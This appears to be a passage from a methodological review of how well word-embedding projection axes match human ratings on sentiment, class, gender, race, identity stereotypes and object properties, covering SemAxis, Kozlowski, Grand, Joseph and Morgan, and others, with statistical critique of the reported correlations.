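An axis can have a high AUC without being able to tell a pleasant word from a wonderful one, because the AUC only compares positive words with negative ones. Kendall's tau compares every word with every other. If $C$ pairs of words come in the same order in the scores and in the ratings, and $D$ pairs come in the opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

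$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Suppose people rank four words from worst to best as "awful", "dull", "nice" and "superb", and the axis swaps "dull" and "nice". Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. SemAxis had a tau of 0.48 on standard English, with about 74% of pairs in the right order, and 0.57 on Twitter, with about 79%.

An and colleagues also sorted the words into positive, neutral and negative, which is much harder than ordering them along an axis because it requires deciding where the neutral zone begins. To draw the boundaries, they used the known proportions of the three classes in the test data, which a researcher with unrated words would not have. Even with this help, SemAxis had an F1 score of only 61.0 out of 100 on standard English, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

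Still, SemAxis did better than all the more elaborate methods in the comparison. The next best was Densifier, which learns a rotation of the whole vector space and had an AUC of 91.0% and a tau of 0.46 on standard English.

The test covered only the sentiment axis because sentiment had established ratings and rival methods to compare with. An and colleagues argue that the result carries over to their other axes because the method builds every axis from its pole words in the same way.

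They are right about the arithmetic, but a good axis also needs suitable pole words and a text in which writers reveal the contrast. Sentiment meets both conditions well, because English has many common words for good and bad, and people express approval and disapproval on almost any subject. Writers rarely reveal whether something is "exogenous" or "endogenous", another of the 732 SemAxis contrasts.

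The sentiment axis also had better pole words than the 732 ready-made axes. It used ten hand-picked words per pole, whereas each ready-made axis starts from one pair of antonyms and adds their nearest neighbours. When An and colleagues built sentiment axes the second way, from 100 pairings of the hand-picked words, the average AUC was 80.6%. Some of those pairings were poor opposites, such as "happy" and "evil", so a well-matched pair may do better. But 80.6% is probably a fairer guide to the ready-made axes than 92.2%, though it too applies only to sentiment. An and colleagues list the lack of numerical tests on other axes as a limitation.

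### Class, gender and race

Kozlowski and colleagues tested three axes that matter more to sociologists. They recruited 398 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on each of three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and white to African American. The items were occupations, clothes, sports, music genres, vehicles, foods and first names. Respondents had to decide, for instance, how upper class a steak is and how masculine a minivan is. The researchers averaged the answers, weighting them so that the sample matched the US population in sex, race and education. They then correlated the averages with projection scores from three embeddings:

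| Text and algorithm | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams (books, 2000–2012), word2vec | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News, word2vec | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages), GloVe | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender scores account for 58% to 81% of the variance in the ratings, and the class scores for about a third. Each figure is uncertain because there are only 59 items. A correlation of 0.53, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.69, so the small differences among the three class figures mean little.

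In a 2018 preprint of the article, Kozlowski and colleagues suggest four reasons why class does worse than gender. The survey respondents may disagree more about class, and so may the writers of the texts. The writers may also see class differently from the respondents. Finally, either measure may not capture what it is meant to.

A mismatch between the two measures is a more plausible explanation than disagreement among respondents. The respondents rated items from working class to upper class, while the axis ran from poor to rich, and a carpenter with a good income may still count as working class. Disagreement can't have added much noise. Individual answers had an average standard deviation of 23.1 points on the class and race scales, compared with 20.8 for gender, but averaging 398 answers reduces the error of the mean to about 1.2 points.

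Kozlowski and colleagues also looked at each kind of item separately. They took all the pairs that respondents had rated clearly differently, such as steak and hamburger on class, and checked whether the Google News scores put the two in the same order. On the class scale, the scores matched the respondents' order for 96% of sports pairs and 94% of food pairs, but only 61% of occupation pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Sociologists treat occupation as one of the main components of class, so a researcher using the affluence axis to rank jobs should be wary of the overall correlation of 0.58.

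On race, the scores ordered 95% of the pairs of first names correctly, but only 55% of the pairs of clothes and 52% of the pairs of occupations. The respondents saw hardly any racial difference among the clothes, whose average ratings had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 32.5 for the names. The correlation of 0.75 therefore probably depends heavily on the eight names, such as "Jamal" and "Connor". These names were an easy test because the researchers had taken them from lists of the names that best predicted whether a child born in California was black or white.

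The book embedding did much worse on race, with a correlation of 0.27, and Kozlowski and colleagues offer possible reasons. The books include many technical reports and scientific works, which contain little of the narrative in which racial associations appear. The lower-case text may also have weakened the result, since the axis had only five word pairs and "black" and "white" were ambiguous. In the preprint, the axis had four pairs and the correlation was 0.17. This fits the idea that the axis had too few pairs, though such a small change could have other causes. Building the Google News axis from the lower-case pairs alone would test the idea more directly, by showing how far its correlation of 0.75 falls.

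Scores and ratings can agree and both be wrong about history. Kozlowski and colleagues point out in the preprint that Black musicians in Detroit helped to create techno in the 1980s, but the respondents and the Google News embedding both placed techno towards the white end of the scale. This agreement counts as a success for a measure of present-day associations.

### Twenty scales from 1958

The Mechanical Turk survey covers three contrasts in one period. For a broader test, Kozlowski and colleagues used ratings by 30 college students, which the psychologists James Jenkins, Wallace Russell and George Suci published in 1958. The 20 scales include hard to soft, fast to slow and good to bad. Using an embedding trained on books from 1950 to 1959, Kozlowski and colleagues built an axis for each scale from its own two words and several similar pairs. They scored 349 of the 360 entries and dropped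 the other 11 because they were phrases, such as "neurotic man", or were too rare in the books, such as "briny".

All 20 correlations with the students' ratings were positive and statistically significant at the 1% level. Six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel, good–bad, beautiful–ugly and true–false. Kozlowski and colleagues note that scales were generally harder to recover from text when the students' ratings varied little. They give the example of rounded–angular, where the students placed most words near the middle.

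With 349 words, a correlation of only about 0.14 is significant at the 1% level, even though it accounts for just 2% of the variance. The significant results make it very unlikely that any of the 20 axes is unrelated to its ratings, but they don't show that all 20 are good enough to use.

The four strong scales that Kozlowski and colleagues name (kind, good, beautiful and true) all contrast a term of approval with a term of disapproval. A single axis of good and bad might correlate well with all four sets of ratings, so the four successes may not be independent.

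Some of the weaker results may come from the pole words and not from the text. The rounded–angular axis, for example, includes the pair "dull" and "sharp", but books often use these words in phrases like "dull lecture" and "sharp mind", which have nothing to do with shape. The students may also have rated something different from what the axis measures. "Rounded" has a literal meaning for an apple but only a figurative one for an abstract noun, and an embedding mixes the two.

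Even so, the 1958 test supports the historical use of embeddings in a way the modern survey cannot. It shows that book text from the 1950s carries some of the associations that students reported at the time, on scales not designed with embeddings in mind.

### Size, danger and the cost of cities

The way people talk partly creates connotations such as class and kindness. It doesn't determine the size of an elephant, so it is less obvious that word vectors should reflect size. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do. They noted that overall similarity between words hides distinctions that people make easily. For example, dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. The two animals should therefore be close together on an axis from small to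 big and far apart on an axis from safe to dangerous.

The researchers used nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. Most had 50 members. They combined the categories with 17 properties, including size, speed, cost, danger, intelligence and wetness. Some combinations make no sense, such as first names by temperature, so they used their own judgement and a preliminary survey to select 56. For each one, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers then discarded four combinations, such as cities by temperature, because the raters hardly agreed, which left 52 tests.

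They built each axis from three words at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They then averaged the nine differences between a word at one end and a word at the other, which is equivalent to the pooled method. The vectors came from GloVe, trained on 42 billion words of web text.

Half of the 52 correlations were above 0.47 and half below. In 32 tests, the agreement was statistically significant both by Pearson's correlation and by the share of pairs that the scores put in the same order as the ratings. The median share was 65%, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, well below the 0.48 that SemAxis reached on sentiment. The results varied enormously, as a selection shows:

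| Category and property | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Professions by gender | 0.92 | 84% |
| Weather by danger | 0.79 | 80% |
| Cities by danger | 0.71 | 77% |
| Animals by danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| Sports by danger | 0.38 | 63% |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.08 | 55% |
| Professions by location (indoors or outdoors) | −0.12 | 45% |
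| Cities by cost | −0.15 | 47% |

Gender and danger worked in all six categories in which the researchers tested them. Size worked for animals and mythological creatures, so word vectors carry some information about physical properties. Cost failed in all three of its categories (cities, clothing and states). Intelligence worked for first names, with a correlation of 0.65, but not for animals or cities.

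These failures are evidence against the argument that success on sentiment carries over to other axes. With the same formula and the same embedding, Grand and colleagues could rank cities by danger but not by cost. Unreliable ratings do not explain the failures. When the researchers split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, the median correlation was 0.94. The failures also were not simply the tests on which raters agreed least.

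Grand and colleagues suggest that people may describe some properties in many different words, or seldom mention them in writing, which would leave an embedding little to learn from. The second suggestion fits professions by location, since few writers mention that an accountant works indoors, just as few write "female nurse". News about cities covers crime and war but seldom the price of a cup of coffee. Neither explanation has much predictive power yet, so a researcher cannot tell in advance whether the axis for a new property will work on a new category.

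The study also provides evidence that an axis needs both ends. When Grand and colleagues projected the words onto only one end, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. Even picking the better end for each test after seeing the ratings gave worse results than subtracting one end from the other. As with "woman" and "man", the subtraction evidently removes a lot that "big" and "small" have in common.

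The choice of embedding also affected the results. The median correlation was 0.33 for word2vec and 0.41 for FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words. Two models that compute contextual vectors, BERT (0.42) and the older ELMo (0.26), did no better than GloVe. But word2vec and GloVe performed almost equally on class and gender in the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, so neither algorithm is better in general.

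### Whether survey error makes the figures conservative

Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that a Mechanical Turk survey is likely to contain bias and measurement error. They argue that these flaws can only weaken the match between ratings and scores, and that their correlations are therefore "conservative estimates" of the real agreement.

For random error the argument is sound. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to everything else, then on average

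$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where the reliability is the share of the variance in the average ratings that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.80 would show up as about 0.57.

But modern surveys of this kind have very little random error to correct. Grand and colleagues found a median reliability of 0.94 between two halves of their raters. At that reliability, a correlation of 0.47 rises only to 0.48. (They used a larger correction, dividing by the reliability itself, and obtained a median of 0.52.) The survey of 398 people has even less noise in its averages. The correction could matter more for the 1958 ratings, which are averages over only 30 students.

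Bias, by contrast, can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Of the Mechanical Turk respondents, 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% in the census data, and their average age was 34 instead of 47. Kozlowski and colleagues weighted the answers by education but not by age. If younger people who spend a lot of time online share more associations with the writers of news and web pages than the general public does, the correlations would overstate how well the embeddings reflect the public's views. The bias could also lower the correlations. In the preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues reason that news writers differ culturally from the respondents, and that texts by people more like the respondents would match the ratings better. It would take a second sample to tell which effect is larger.

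Errors in the ratings can also be related to errors in the scores. A respondent who does not know how upper class bluegrass is may instead rate how much they admire it. Scores on the affluence axis may also reflect admiration, since its pole words include "priceless" and "worthless". These errors would then raise the correlation between ratings and scores, even though they have nothing to do with class. The formula above does not cover this case because it assumes that the errors are unrelated.

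The choice of items has a more predictable effect. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their 59 items to vary widely on the three scales, and Grand and colleagues chose 20 typically male names, 20 typically female ones and 10 unisex ones to increase the spread in gender. A wide spread is useful for finding out whether an axis works at all, but it raises the correlation. If the spread of the scores grows by a factor $k$ while the scatter of the ratings around the straight line stays the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

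$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}.$$

With a spread one and a half times as wide, a correlation of 0.47 becomes 0.62.

Grand and colleagues ran this experiment in reverse. In the 32 successful tests, they removed the items with the highest and lowest ratings, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the share of variance that the scores account for dropped from 37% to 22%. The reliability of the ratings also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, and the two declines were indistinguishable in a statistical model. They take this as evidence that a few extreme items do not explain the method's success. This is a fair conclusion, since 0.47 is far from zero. But 0.47 is the more realistic figure for a researcher who wants to rank ordinary professions or middle-sized animals, and it comes only from tests in which the method had already worked.

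## Tests against surveys of beliefs about people

Stereotypes are mostly about kinds of people, so an axis that can order sports and foods still needs a test on words such as "judge", "daughter" and "thug", which Joseph and Morgan call identities. They compared word vectors with surveys on 17 dimensions and varied almost every choice a researcher makes in building an axis to find out which choices matter.

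The paper's opening example is a dispute over the word "thugs". In 2015, during protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a television presenter defended calling the protesters thugs. Carl Stokes, a city councilman, objected and called them children whom society had pushed aside. On average, the survey respondents thought that 42.4% of thugs are black. They gave a higher figure only for criminals, 47.3%.

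### Fifty-seven identities on 17 dimensions

Joseph and Morgan recruited 252 American workers on Mechanical Turk and rejected five who failed attention checks. Each of the other 247 rated four identities picked at random, so each identity had about 15 raters. The questions covered four kinds of belief:

| Kind of belief | Dimensions | What respondents did |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 2 | Placed the identity between "young" and "old", and between "always male" and "always female" |
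| Race or ethnicity | White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern | Estimated what percentage of, say, all bullies belong to each group |
| Feeling | Evaluation, potency, activity | Placed the identity between two opposites, such as "powerless, little" and "powerful, big" |
| Institutions | Family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education, religion | Rated how strongly the identity brings each institution to mind |

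The 57 identities were mostly in groups of six, such as medical roles (including "surgeon" and "patient"), family roles, and insults (including "jerk" and "goon"), plus three extras. The analysis left out "police officer" because some embeddings have no vectors for two-word phrases.

Asking what percentage of white people are white confused respondents in pilot tests. Joseph and Morgan therefore left out the race question for "Asian", "Arab" and three similar identities, and the gender question for six words such as "man" and "girl". But they kept the gender question for "mother", "son" and the other four family words. As a result, the gender data included six identities that are gendered by definition, while the race data included none that are defined by race.

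Only 15 people rated each identity, which could have made the averages unreliable, but they can be checked against an earlier survey. The sociologists Lynn Smith-Lovin and Dawn Robinson had collected evaluation, potency and activity ratings for 654 identities, and most of the averages that the two surveys share agree within their margins of error. Joseph and Morgan did not record who their raters were, so nobody can reweight the answers to match the US population, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with theirs.

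They also used the Smith-Lovin and Robinson ratings as a separate test set, along with two others. The second test set was the gender ratings of occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues, of which this analysis used 287. The third, from Oshin Agarwal and colleagues, has ratings of 195 nationalities and occupations on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extroversion and agreeableness.

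### What changed the correlation

For each dimension, Joseph and Morgan calculated the Pearson correlation between the average ratings and the projection scores. They repeated this with twelve public embeddings, several sets of pole words and five published scoring methods, and used a regression to estimate how much each choice raised or lowered the correlation.

The first scoring method takes the cosine between a word's vector and the average of the pair differences. The second uses the main direction among the pairs instead of the average. The third takes the difference between the word's average cosines with the two poles. The fourth compares the word's distances to the poles. The fifth, by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, also uses the main direction among the pairs but does not divide by the length of the word's vector, so a longer vector can get a larger score.

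Race and institutions have no opposites, so most methods needed a substitute for the second pole. Joseph and Morgan contrasted white people with black people, and every other racial group with white people. They contrasted the family with politics, and every other institution with the family. A word with a high score for medicine is therefore closer to medicine than to family life.

The average correlation over all combinations and all four surveys was 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the ratings. A careful researcher should expect a higher correlation, because this average includes embeddings and pole words that nobody would choose after seeing how poorly they perform. The four kinds of choice differed greatly in how much they affected the correlation.

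A poor embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35. The differences were smaller among embeddings with 300 numbers per word. Nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension.

The choice of pole words usually made little difference to the correlation with the survey. The exception was gender, where pole words copied from the survey question lowered the correlation by about 0.5 compared with a list based on "he" and "she".

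Even the scoring method with the best mathematical justification improved results only marginally. Methods that adjust a word's scores across related dimensions, such as all five racial groups, did slightly better.

The choice of dimension had the largest effect on accuracy. Medicine, gender and family were among the most accurate dimensions, and age and most of the racial groups were among the least. Evaluation and potency were more accurate than activity.

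Joseph and Morgan conclude that what a researcher measures matters more than how they measure it. This holds for someone who already uses a large embedding and sensible pole words. It is less certain for pole words in general, because earlier studies had supplied alternative lists mainly for gender and race, leaving much less to compare for a dimension such as justice.

The failure on gender also shows that an obvious choice of pole words can work badly. The survey's slider ran from "always male" to "always female", so the pole words copied from it were presumably "male" and "female". Joseph and Morgan do not explain why these did so badly, but one possible reason is that people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse", which puts "male" next to occupations that readers think of as female. "He" and "she" avoid this problem because writers use them whether or not the person's gender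 is surprising. One could check this explanation by seeing whether "nurse" falls on the male side of the failed axis.

### Spread or salience

Gender and race are both among the first things people notice about a stranger, but only gender could be measured well. Joseph and Morgan found that accuracy tended to be higher on dimensions where the identities' average ratings varied more. Across the 17 dimensions, this variance had a correlation of 0.91 with the dimension's effect on accuracy. Kozlowski and colleagues had noticed a weaker form of this pattern in the 1958 ratings.

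Joseph and Morgan interpret the pattern to mean that embeddings best capture the distinctions people rely on when they decide what to call one another. Kozlowski and colleagues had cautioned that the variance of a scale is weak evidence of how people use the distinction in social life, so Joseph and Morgan ran a second survey to find out.

Joseph and Morgan asked 402 other people 40 questions each. In a typical question, respondents chose which of "adult", "sister", "son" and "lady" a mother is most likely to be. In others, they chose which of four people a mother is most likely to be seen with. They could also answer that all four were equally likely or unlikely, and did so about 40% of the time. From the remaining 9,597 answers, the researchers estimated how strongly a difference between two identities on each dimension affected the choice. Respondents rarely expected one person to hold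 both a "good" identity and a "bad" one, but they expected powerful people to be seen with less powerful ones. Dimensions with a wider spread of ratings tended to affect the choices more, with a correlation of 0.86.

There is a plainer explanation for the link between spread and accuracy. Suppose that each score, once converted to the rating scale, equals the true rating plus an error unrelated to it. If the true ratings have standard deviation $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $e$, the correlation is

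$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

If the ratings are spread twice as widely as the errors ($s = 2e$), then $r$ is 0.89. If they are spread half as widely ($s = e/2$), $r$ is 0.45, even though the embedding is equally precise in both cases. Similarly, a ruler with an error of one centimetre can rank adults by height quite well but can hardly rank new pencils by length, because their lengths are so similar.

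The spread of answers in this survey depended heavily on its design. Joseph and Morgan chose six identities to represent each of five institutions (politics, family, justice, medicine and business). They added education and religion later, and none of the 57 identities is a religious role. Those two dimensions were the least accurate of the seven, though most people would consider religion an important part of American life. The race sliders all started at 20%, which may have kept answers close together. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a set of identities with strong racial associations and weak gender associations might have reversed the positions of race and gender.

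The labelling survey is also inconclusive. Before estimating each dimension's importance, Joseph and Morgan rescaled its ratings, which normally means dividing them by their standard deviation, $s$. If a difference of one point on the original scale changes people's choices by $b$, a difference of one standard deviation changes them by $b \times s$. So even if respondents gave every point on every scale the same weight, the dimensions with the most widely spread ratings would appear most important. The rescaling may therefore account for part of the 0.86.

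The two accounts are compatible up to a point. People may place identities far apart on a dimension because they care about it, and the wide spread then raises the correlation. The disagreement is over whether salience improves accuracy when the spread stays the same. Rearranging the formula gives a way to find out, because it allows the error to be calculated from the correlation and the spread:

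$$e = \frac{s\,\sqrt{1 - r^2}}{r}.$$

In an invented example, gender has a spread of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.80, which implies an error of 0.18. A racial dimension with half the spread and the same error should have a correlation of about 0.55. If its actual correlation is 0.20, its error is 0.59, more than three times as large, so the narrow spread cannot fully explain the low correlation. A researcher could also pick subsets of identities that have the same spread on gender and on race, and compare the correlations directly. Neither test needs a new survey, because *embedding impressions*, the archive of data and code published by Joseph and Morgan (2020), includes every respondent's rating of every identity.

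The race axis that Kozlowski and colleagues tested ordered first names far more accurately than clothes, and the survey ratings of the names were spread about seven times as widely as those of the clothes. Race's general importance in American life cannot explain the difference in accuracy, because both tests used the race dimension.

The spread of the ratings alone cannot explain why most embeddings failed on age. Among the twelve embeddings, Joseph and Morgan found consistently high correlations with age only in NumberBatch, which draws on the statements in ConceptNet as well as on text. The age ratings have the same spread whichever embedding they are compared with, so NumberBatch must make smaller errors on age. Salience does not explain the difference either, since American attitudes to age were also the same throughout. The difference suggests that accuracy also depends on what the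 source material records about a dimension.

### Single beliefs

A correlation describes a whole set of identities, but a historian may want to know about one belief, such as how old people imagine a boy to be. Joseph and Morgan tested individual beliefs by ranking identities. They took all the identities that respondents had rated younger or older than "boy", after allowing for the margin of error, and counted how many the embedding placed on the correct side. Guessing would get 50% right. They repeated this test for every other identity and dimension.

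| Ratings | Identities | Dimensions | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Morgan | 56 | 17 | 74.9% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 287 | Gender | 82.1% |
| Smith-Lovin and Robinson | 654 | Evaluation, potency, activity | 72.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 195 | Big Five personality traits | 71.4% |

These percentages are optimistic because they use, for each dimension, whichever combination of embedding, pole words and scoring method correlated best with the same ratings. Someone without a survey could not have made that selection. Picking the best of many tries also raises the correlation by chance. With 56 identities, correlations between unrelated lists have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the best of 60 independent tries (twelve embeddings times five scoring methods) would average about 0.3 even if none of the axes measured anything. The inflation here is smaller because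 the real tries overlap heavily, but it will be greatest for the dimensions that work least well.

Accuracy depended most on how extreme the belief was. For identities at the far ends of a dimension, the ranking was almost perfect. Near the middle, accuracy varied widely, and for some identities it was worse than guessing. Joseph and Morgan also looked at how much the raters disagreed, how common the word is and how many senses WordNet lists for it. Only the distance from the middle predicted accuracy in all four sets of ratings. Together, the four factors accounted for 17% to 34% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the survey.

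A constant error would produce much of this pattern too. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $e$, the chance of putting two identities in the right order when their true ratings differ by $d$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,e}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For $d = 2e$ the chance is 92%, and for $d = e/2$ it is 64%. An identity at the end of a scale is far from most of the others, while one in the middle has many close neighbours. The embedding can be no more precise about toddlers than about bankers and still rank toddlers better by age.

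The formula does not explain every case. On the dimension of blackness, the best method ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did poorly on "liberal", which was similar to those two words on the other factors. Joseph and Morgan do not explain the difference.

They suggest that researchers may be safest studying only the most extreme results from an embedding. The advice is sensible, but their evidence supports it only indirectly. They showed that identities with extreme *ratings* get accurate scores, but a researcher with no survey sees only extreme *scores*, and a score can be extreme because of its error. If scores and ratings are linearly related with correlation $r$, a word whose score is two standard deviations above average has an expected rating only $2r$ standard deviations above average. At the overall correlation of 0.32, that is 0.64, which is not extreme. At 0.80, it is 1.6.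 The advice is therefore much safer for gender than for race.

### A debiased embedding with other identities

The choice of identities also affects tests of debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues had released an embedding debiased to remove gender stereotypes. When Joseph and Morgan projected identities from the Bolukbasi data onto the embedding's gender direction, the correlation with people's gender beliefs was 0.05, which suggests that the debiasing had worked. When they used the identities from their own survey, the correlation was 0.4. They argue that researchers have tested debiasing almost entirely on occupations and gender, and that success there may not carry over to other identities.

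The warning is reasonable, but the two numbers support it only weakly. The debiasing method deliberately leaves gender in words that are gendered by definition, and Joseph and Morgan's gender ratings include "mother", "father", "brother", "sister", "son" and "daughter". These six words could produce a good part of the 0.4 without any stereotype. Repeating the test without them would show how much is left.

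The correlation of 0.05 is also uncertain. Joseph and Morgan report a p-value of 0.84 for it, but with all 287 occupations the p-value would be about 0.40. A p-value of 0.84 corresponds to about 18 identities. If the test did use so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.43 to 0.50, which includes 0.4.

Another part of their argument, which does not depend on these figures, is that removing one kind of bias need not remove others. According to earlier research they cite, NumberBatch has the least gender bias of the embeddings compared, yet it is the one that tracks beliefs about age. A company that chose it to avoid sexism in hiring software might end up with more ageism.

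### Identities from Twitter profiles

People describe themselves online in terms that older surveys never covered, such as "grad student" or "proud patriot". In *Measuring Stereotypes using Entity-Centric Data*, Madani, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), including Joseph, asked 140 people to rate 250 common phrases from Twitter profiles on gender, race, age and partisanship. The partisanship scale ran from "always Democrat" to "always Republican".

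Ordinary embeddings place "Democrat" and "Republican" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences, although hardly anyone is both. Madani and colleagues therefore also trained models on lists of the phrases people used to describe themselves in each of about 3.5 million profiles. They trained one model, using word2vec, on these lists alone. For another, they adapted Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a whole phrase into a vector. If "assistant professor" and "Bernie supporter" often appear in the same profiles, training moves their vectors together. It moves the vector for "proud patriot" away from theirs if that phrase never appears with them.

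The adapted Sentence-BERT model ranked 67.3% of the comparisons correctly. Word2vec trained on the profiles got 64.5% and the original Sentence-BERT 60.7%, while two other standard language models did little better than guessing. Nearly all the models did best on gender, as in the earlier study.

The best result is below the 74.9% that Joseph and Morgan reported, even though Madani and colleagues left out pairs whose average ratings were within a standard deviation of each other. The methods in the later study did not benefit from choosing the best combination separately for each dimension. Its ratings are also noisier, since some phrases had only three raters. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 points out of 100, the average of three answers has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with about 5 for fifteen.

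The results for partisanship bear on the dispute over spread and salience. The three models trained on Twitter profiles ranked partisanship significantly better than the three that were not. All six were tested against the same ratings, with the same spread, so the improvement must come from smaller errors, as with age and NumberBatch. Twitter users state their politics in their profiles, so the profiles contain more information about partisanship than general prose does.

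The gain did not carry over to other material. On 343 occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues, the original Sentence-BERT ranked 78.3% of the comparisons correctly, and the adapted versions about 75%. Models trained on Wikipedia biographies did no better than the unadapted ones on the Twitter phrases. A researcher who adapts a model to one community's language therefore has to test it on identities from that community, because the model could do well on occupations and poorly on other identities.

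Race was again an exception, because word2vec trained on profiles did worse than the adapted Sentence-BERT on race but better on the other three dimensions. Madani and colleagues traced this to pole words that were too rare in the profiles, especially those for Hispanic people. The poor results on race may therefore be partly due to how researchers have built the axes. *Anchoring race* (2026) supports this possibility. It found that personal names make effective poles for race, and that axes from sub-Saharan African and European names agree best with human ratings.

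## What happens when the pole words change

Two researchers who measure the same idea in the same embedding can get different scores if they choose different pole words. Joseph and Morgan found that this choice usually had little effect on how well the scores agreed with their survey, but for most dimensions they had few alternative lists to try. Effects were larger in studies that kept the vectors fixed and swapped many words. Researchers have since devised two ways to check a list of pole words without collecting human ratings.

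### One pair, ten pairs or forty

An and colleagues measured how much an axis's accuracy depends on the pair of words that defines it. They matched each of the ten positive words from their sentiment test with each of the ten negative ones and built a separate axis from each of the 100 pairs. The average AUC, the chance that a positive word scores higher than a negative one, was 78.2%. The best pair was "good" and "bad", with 92.4%, and the worst was "happy" and "evil", with 67.2%.

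The best single pair therefore matched the full lists' score of 92.2%. But a researcher who has no labelled words to test on cannot tell which pair is best, and using all the words avoids having to choose. Averaging the 100 pair differences gives the same axis as the full lists, so differences that score 78.2% on average combine into an axis that scores 92.2%. "Happy" names a feeling and "evil" a moral judgement, so their difference contrasts feelings with morals as well as good with bad. Most of the other pairs lack this extra contrast, so averaging shrinks it.

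Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word raised the average only to 80.6%, and the worst result to just over 71%. One likely reason is that the neighbours of "happy" are mostly other words for feelings, so adding them averages out the peculiarities of "happy" but keeps the contrast between feelings and morals. Ten words that a person picks separately are more varied.

An and colleagues also used the highest-rated and lowest-rated words from two sentiment dictionaries, ANEW and LabMT, as poles. These poles did worse than the average single pair, with AUCs of 77.8% and 67.5%. The words people rate as most pleasant or unpleasant evidently don't always make good poles. Perhaps many of them name particular things, such as a holiday or a crime, and their vectors mostly reflect those subjects.

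Kozlowski and colleagues, on the other hand, found little difference between axes built from 10 pairs and from 40. A simple model shows why both results can be right. Suppose that all the pair differences have length 1, that the average cosine between any two of them is $c$, and that they have nothing in common except one shared contrast. The cosine between an axis averaged from $n$ pairs and the shared contrast is then

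$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,c}{1 + (n-1)\,c}}.$$

| Number of pairs | Cosine with the shared contrast if c = 0.5 | Cosine with the shared contrast if c = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Both values of $c$ are realistic. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports an average cosine of 0.5 among ten gender pairs, and the average for a published set of soft and hard words is about 0.17. In both columns, most of the improvement comes from increasing the number of pairs from one to ten. An and colleagues compared axes from the top row, where the result depends heavily on which pair is chosen. Kozlowski and colleagues compared axes from the two lower rows, and their pairs were also better matched than "happy" and "evil".

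The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability grows with the number of questions. A longer test gives more consistent results but can still measure the wrong thing. Likewise, forty word pairs with the same flaw produce a very stable axis that contains the flaw.

### What published word lists contain

Few researchers write their lists from scratch. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of pole words, which they call seeds, from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Others used dictionaries, census data, crowd workers or the text under study. The papers often gave no reason for their choices, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

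Some of the lists mix the idea they are named for with other ideas. One list of "unpleasant" words includes "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If a newspaper often reports on poverty in a particular group, that group will score as unpleasant even if no reporter expresses any dislike of it. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who uses it to test whether a text ties women to housework will find a link partly because those words already refer to women. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds prejudices about weight and age into the measure.

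Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of list matters with a hypothetical study of whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romances and on Goodreads reviews of history and biography. They then measured how close each of six lists of female words from published papers lay to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so a scholar's conclusion about the two genres would depend on the list.

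Some of that disagreement is expected, because the six lists do not all refer to the same thing. One has words such as "woman", "girl" and "she", while another has stereotypically female occupations, such as "nanny" and "counselor". A text can describe women warmly but nannies coldly. But all six lists come from work on gender, so a researcher who copies one without reading it closely could easily miss the difference.

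Antoniak and Mimno also measured coherence, or how well each axis separates its own pole words. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis, found the average rank of each pole's words, and rescaled the gap between the two averages to run from 0 to 1. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia articles, one pair of published lists, with "sister" and "mother" on one list and "brother" and "father" on the other, had a coherence of 0.91. Another pair for the same contrast, with rarer words such as "sororal" and "countrywoman", scored 0.38. Lists of typical Black and white American surnames scored 0.05, partly because "Harris" and "Robinson" appear on both.

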